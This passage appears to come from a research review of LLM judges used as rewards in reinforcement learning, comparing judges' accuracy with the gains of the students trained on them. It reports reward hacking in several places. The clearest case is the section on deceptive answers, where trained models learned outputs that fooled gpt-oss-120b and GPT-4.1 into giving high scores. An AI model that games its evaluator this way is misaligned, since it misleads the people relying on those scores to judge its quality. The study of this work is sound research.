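A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. The rating is the answer's reward, and GRPO compares it with the ratings of the other seven answers.

Rating each answer over several matches reduces the effect of the judge's mistakes. RRM-32B was right on 67.4% of the GPQA pairs in PPE. If it is equally accurate here and only one of the eight answers is correct, that answer will win about 67% of its matches, while the wrong answers will win just under half of theirs on average. But the ratings are only relative, so if all eight answers are wrong, one can still get the highest rating, and training will reinforce it. With an answer key, all eight would get the same reward, and the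 model would learn nothing from them.

The 7B model's accuracy on GPQA rose from 26.8% to 40.9%, and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro also rose steadily during training. Both tests have answer keys, so deceiving the judge could not have raised these scores.

The size of the GPQA gain is harder to interpret. The starting score is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which is low for a model trained to reason. Guo and colleagues limited responses to about 8,000 tokens, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish within that limit. RRM-32B had also been trained on checked answers to questions from a version of WebInstruct, so labels may have influenced the rewards indirectly. The experiment didn't include a model trained on a scalar reward model's scores for comparison, so it can't show that the judge's reasoning was necessary.

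### More accurate judges, slightly better students

Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues included that comparison in *RLLM*, which is also a section of the paper by Aggarwal and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 mathematics problems without reference answers and tested it on five sets of competition problems. The model averaged 35.2% before training.

Training on the scores of three scalar reward models gave averages of 29.8%, 36.0% and 36.1%. The 36.0% came from the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which the researchers describe as the best public reward model on RewardBench 2. With Qwen3-32B as a thinking judge, the average was 41.9%, and with a J1-trained version of the same judge, it was 43.4%. The larger size of these judges can't fully explain the improvement, because Qwen3-1.7B reached 38.8% by judging its own answers, and it is less than a quarter of the size of the scalar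 models.

The researchers trained the J1 judge on answers that Qwen3-1.7B had written and gpt-oss-120b had labelled as correct or incorrect. They also measured several judges' accuracy on a fixed set of such answers. They gave some judges reference answers, both in this test and when training the student.

| Judge | Accuracy on fixed answers | Student's average in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.6% | 38.8% |
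| Qwen3-1.7B, J1-trained | 56.9% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with reference answers | 70.6% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.3% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reference answers | 87.1% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, J1-trained | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, J1-trained, with reference answers | 92.4% | 43.2% |

The judges' accuracy varies by 36 points, but the students' scores vary by less than 6. J1 training without reference answers made the 32B judge 10.9 points more accurate but raised its student's score by only 1.5 points. Even that gain is uncertain, because 1.3 of the 1.5 points come from HMMT 2024, one of the five competitions. Each student seems to have answered 30 problems once in that competition, since all the students' scores in the table are multiples of one thirtieth.

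Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that the gains are small partly because the student's answers vary too little. When its answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, the student can't learn anything from even a perfect judge's scores.

A judge trained on one model's answers may also fail to transfer to another's. The researchers trained two more 32B judges in the same way, one on answers by Llama-3.1-8B and the other on answers by Qwen3-8B. Both became more accurate on fixed answers from the model they had trained on. But when they judged Qwen3-1.7B's answers during its training, Qwen3-1.7B reached only 41.1% and 40.4%, slightly less than with the untrained 32B judge.

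### How training finds a judge's weaknesses

A judge's mistake that is rare on a fixed test can become common during training if it rewards bad answers. Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 9 and is always right, except that it gives a 9 to one kind of worthless answer. If one answer in 1,000 is of this kind, the flaw lowers the judge's accuracy on a fixed test by only 0.1 percentage points. But when such an answer appears in a GRPO group with seven answers that score 6, its advantage is 2.65, while each of the others gets −0.38. The model then writes more answers of this kind. This is reward hacking, in which the model's score rises without an improvement in what the score is meant to measure.

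Other mistakes may do no harm. A judge that scores every answer one point too high doesn't change the advantages, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score.

### Training on an imitation of a stronger judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested for reward hacking on a broad mix of user requests. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9 for following instructions, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. Because there was no answer key, the study measures one model's preferences rather than correctness.

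The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7B to 14B parameters to imitate these scores, using about 164,000 examples. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only a score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written thinking as well as its scores, and then trained with GRPO. The reward for a valid score was

1 − (judge's score − gold-standard score)² / 81.

A score that is 3 points off earns 0.89, and one that is 9 points off earns 0. This second stage mainly reduced badly formatted judgments, from 5–10% of outputs to less than 1%.

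After training, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the 14B non-reasoning judge scored 87.8, the 4B reasoning judge 85.9 and the 8B reasoning judge 89.3.

Liu and colleagues then used the judges' scores to train three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. With non-reasoning judges, most of these models eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on. Their gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent it either.

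With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster.

### High scores from deceptive answers

The high scores did not mean that the models had become more helpful. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from the Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it consistently used the same method to deceive gpt-oss-120b, the gold-standard judge. That judge already had instructions to give very low scores to answers written to manipulate it, and it still failed to detect the deception after the researchers made several further changes to its prompt.

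The outputs also deceived GPT-4.1, which compares pairs of answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The 8B Llama model scored 89.6% in creative writing, close to o3's 92.4%, and 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama model, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, also relied on deceptive outputs. It scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost matching o3 on both. Both deceived judges are OpenAI models, so the same outputs might work less well on judges from other companies.

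Training is a harder test of a judge than the three fixed texts that Subramanian planted in answers, because it searches for whatever tricks work on that judge. Tricks that worked on a reasoning judge also worked on the gold standard, gpt-oss-120b, but tricks that worked on a non-reasoning judge did not. This is likely because the reasoning judges copied gpt-oss-120b closely enough to share its weaknesses.

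These results also weaken other evidence based on Arena-Hard. Guo and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on pairs labelled by different judges. The model's Arena-Hard score rose from 18.3 to 55.4 with RRM-32B's labels, 53.8 with RRM-7B's and 51.9 with GPT-4o's. The pairs were fixed in advance, so the model had less opportunity to discover tricks. But the confidence intervals for the three judges overlap, and most of the gain occurred whichever judge supplied the labels.

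The mathematics and science results are more reliable because they are based on answer keys, but they don't rule out deception under heavier training. The *RLLM* students trained on 32 problems at a time for at most 1,000 steps, while Liu and colleagues used a batch size of 1,024 for up to 1,200 steps.

### Imitated reasoning and thinking effort

Liu and colleagues also varied how they trained the judges to reason and how long the judges reasoned. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with gpt-oss-120b and the results of training other models on the judge's scores.

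| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning from GRPO only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning from GRPO only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, imitated reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, imitated reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
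| 4B, imitated reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, imitated reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | High |

The 14B judge with written criteria had the highest agreement, but models trained on its scores still learned to reward hack. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement, yet only the one trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning produced models with high gold-standard scores. Reasoning alone was not enough, as the original Qwen3-4B also brought little improvement when used as a reasoning judge without further training.

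Judges that had learned their thinking from the gold standard, gpt-oss-120b, did better when they thought for longer. The low-, medium- and high-effort judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 thinking tokens. Judges with higher effort agreed more with the gold standard, which also gave higher scores to the models trained on their verdicts. But the highest scores came from deceptive outputs, so these comparisons show which judges best reproduced gpt-oss-120b's judgments, not which would produce the most helpful model.

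### The cost of a judge in the training loop

A reasoning judge has to write a judgment for every answer the student produces. Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight A100 GPUs each to train the student, and another four to run the judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or 7,680 GPU-hours if all the machines ran throughout, half of them for judging. Training with pairwise comparisons took about six times as long on the same hardware as training with separate scores, because the judge had to compare each answer with all the others in its group.

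Training with a more expensive judge doesn't necessarily produce a better model. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks, with judges checking each answer against a list of criteria. They measured each judge's agreement with three expensive reference models by F1 score, where 1 is perfect agreement.

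On the hard medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B both had an F1 of about 0.76 against the reference models' verdicts. An 8B student trained on Gemma's verdicts reached a final score of 0.34, among the strongest results, while training on Qwen3-8B's verdicts left the student below its starting score. Gemma 4 31B had a higher F1 of 0.83, but its student also scored 0.34. F1 helped identify one very weak judge, LFM2 24B, which had an F1 of 0.54 and whose student performed poorly.

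Plesner and colleagues estimate that grading 1,000 medical tasks costs $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the reference models. Opus used about four times as many tokens, so most of the difference comes from the price per token. Opus was too expensive to use as the training judge, so it is unknown whether its verdicts would have produced a better student. The final scores average the verdicts of the three reference models, which come from different companies. A trick that works on only one of them would therefore raise the score less than it would with a single judge.
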